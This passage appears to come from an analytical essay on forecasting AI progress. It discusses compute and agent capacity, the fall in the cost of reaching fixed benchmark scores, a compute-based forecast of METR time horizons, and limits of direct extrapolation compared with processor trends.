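Another upward break may already be under way. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record with 174 points, which is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The record was 154 a year earlier.

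### Agents and the cost of a fixed score

An AI agent works in many steps and must keep rereading its earlier work, so fast memory and fast links between chips matter as much as arithmetic. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an index that counts both, and by that index Epoch AI found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. Raw 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold, so someone tracking operations alone would miss 37 percent of the log growth.

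Costs have changed even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

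If chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year, they account for only about 12 percent of the log decline. The other 88 percent is again a residual, which includes smaller models, more efficient software and changes in profit margins.

The 13-fold average also combines very different rates. The cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition lowers the price. A forecaster who applied the average to a score that models first reached two years ago would therefore expect too large a fall in cost.

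Other studies find slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts posted prices for model quality and finds that they roughly halved each year. Prices per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to offset the lower price per token. Zhu's index is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Removing tests whose questions might have leaked into training data left the ranking of models almost unchanged but changed the index's trend by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the measured decline.

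These estimates measure different things. A buyer who needs a fixed level of performance can pay far less by waiting, but one who always switches to the newest reasoning model may save nothing.

### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues built the most explicit forecast that makes capability depend on compute. They start from two assumptions:

- A model's time horizon depends only on effective compute.
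- Algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, and further improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve.

Under the second assumption, algorithms can keep improving at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing. If developers also divide their compute between experiments and training in constant proportions, then

log growth of time horizon = c × log growth of research compute

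where c is a constant estimated from past data. Halving the log growth of compute, for example from fourfold a year to twofold, would double the time it takes the horizon to double.

They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, models reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the compute growth they require comes after the slowdown.

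To check the theory, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Algorithms within a family are nearly the same, so the time horizon should rise in a straight line with compute on a log scale. A shared slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation, and 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. But the test covered only two families, and the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models.

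The larger problem is that the horizon's growth rate has nearly doubled since then, with the doubling time falling from 7 months to 3.6. If c were constant, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 15-fold a year to cause this. OpenAI's compute growth did not speed up like that in 2024 or 2025, so c must have changed, most likely because reinforcement learning made better use of each operation.

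Compute may still matter as much as the formula implies, since reinforcement learning also runs on chips. In that case, only the starting rate would be different. A working month is about 167 hours, so going from 27 hours to a month takes 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, public models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027. If the log growth of compute halved immediately and the formula held, they would reach it in mid-2028. A slowdown would then delay the milestone by months instead of years, mainly because the milestone is much closer.

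The forecast also assumes that algorithmic research is limited by compute rather than by the number of researchers. Under that assumption, AI systems could not speed up progress simply by doing more of the research. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined whether they were already doing this at Anthropic. According to Newsroom America, it found that the speed of AI progress at the company may have doubled. Outsiders cannot easily check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

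Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against a strict compute limit, because research labour had accelerated and compute had not. He still considers it plausible that compute will become the limit later, and notes that scale-dependent algorithms could have the same effect. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to their model, and a compute slowdown then reduces progress less if the supply of research labour, human or AI, keeps growing quickly.

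### The case for extrapolating capability directly

Some forecasters skip the inputs and extend the capability trend. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's time horizon the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises such uses. This approach has the advantage of including every driver, even those nobody has listed. The curve began to reflect reinforcement learning as soon as the first reasoning models appeared, and nobody had to add a term for it.

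Direct extrapolation still requires choosing which years of data to use. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast made in January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative.

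But by November, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original median. METR had added harder tasks by then, so the comparison is only approximate. The February estimate had a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide to show that a forecast of 24 hours was wrong.

Epoch AI's comparison of curves is the clearest test of direct extrapolation. Several accelerating curves predicted capability six months ahead almost equally well, so the data could not establish how fast capability was growing. The best curve treated reasoning models separately, which added information about a driver, reinforcement learning. This improved the forecast once reasoning models existed, but the researchers chose the split with hindsight.

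A capability curve doesn't measure chip supply or funding. If compute growth slowed in 2028, the curve would show the slowdown only after it had affected new models. Someone tracking inputs could at least warn that the conditions behind the trend were about to change.

### What carries over from processors

The arithmetic of shares and growth factors works for AI compute as it did for clock frequency, but no equally firm formula links compute to capability.

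| | Processors | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| How the drivers combine | A known product | A relationship estimated from past models |
| Unit of the result | Time to run a program | Index points or task length |
| Limits on the drivers | Calculable for heat, leakage and logic depth | Calculable for parts of compute, unknown for algorithms |
| Link between drivers | A shared power budget | Algorithmic gains that may require more compute |
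| Driver missing from forecasts | Supply voltage | Reinforcement learning |
| Effect of leaving it out | Forecasts too high | Forecasts too low |

Borkar's method of finding trends that cannot all continue works for AI chips and the memory or electricity they need, but not for capability, because no equation gives the highest score that a given amount of compute can produce.

Upward breaks are also harder to foresee than downward ones. When a driver approaches a physical limit, forecasters can measure warning signs in advance, such as leakage or heat. But a new training method may not show up in public data until the first model that uses it appears.
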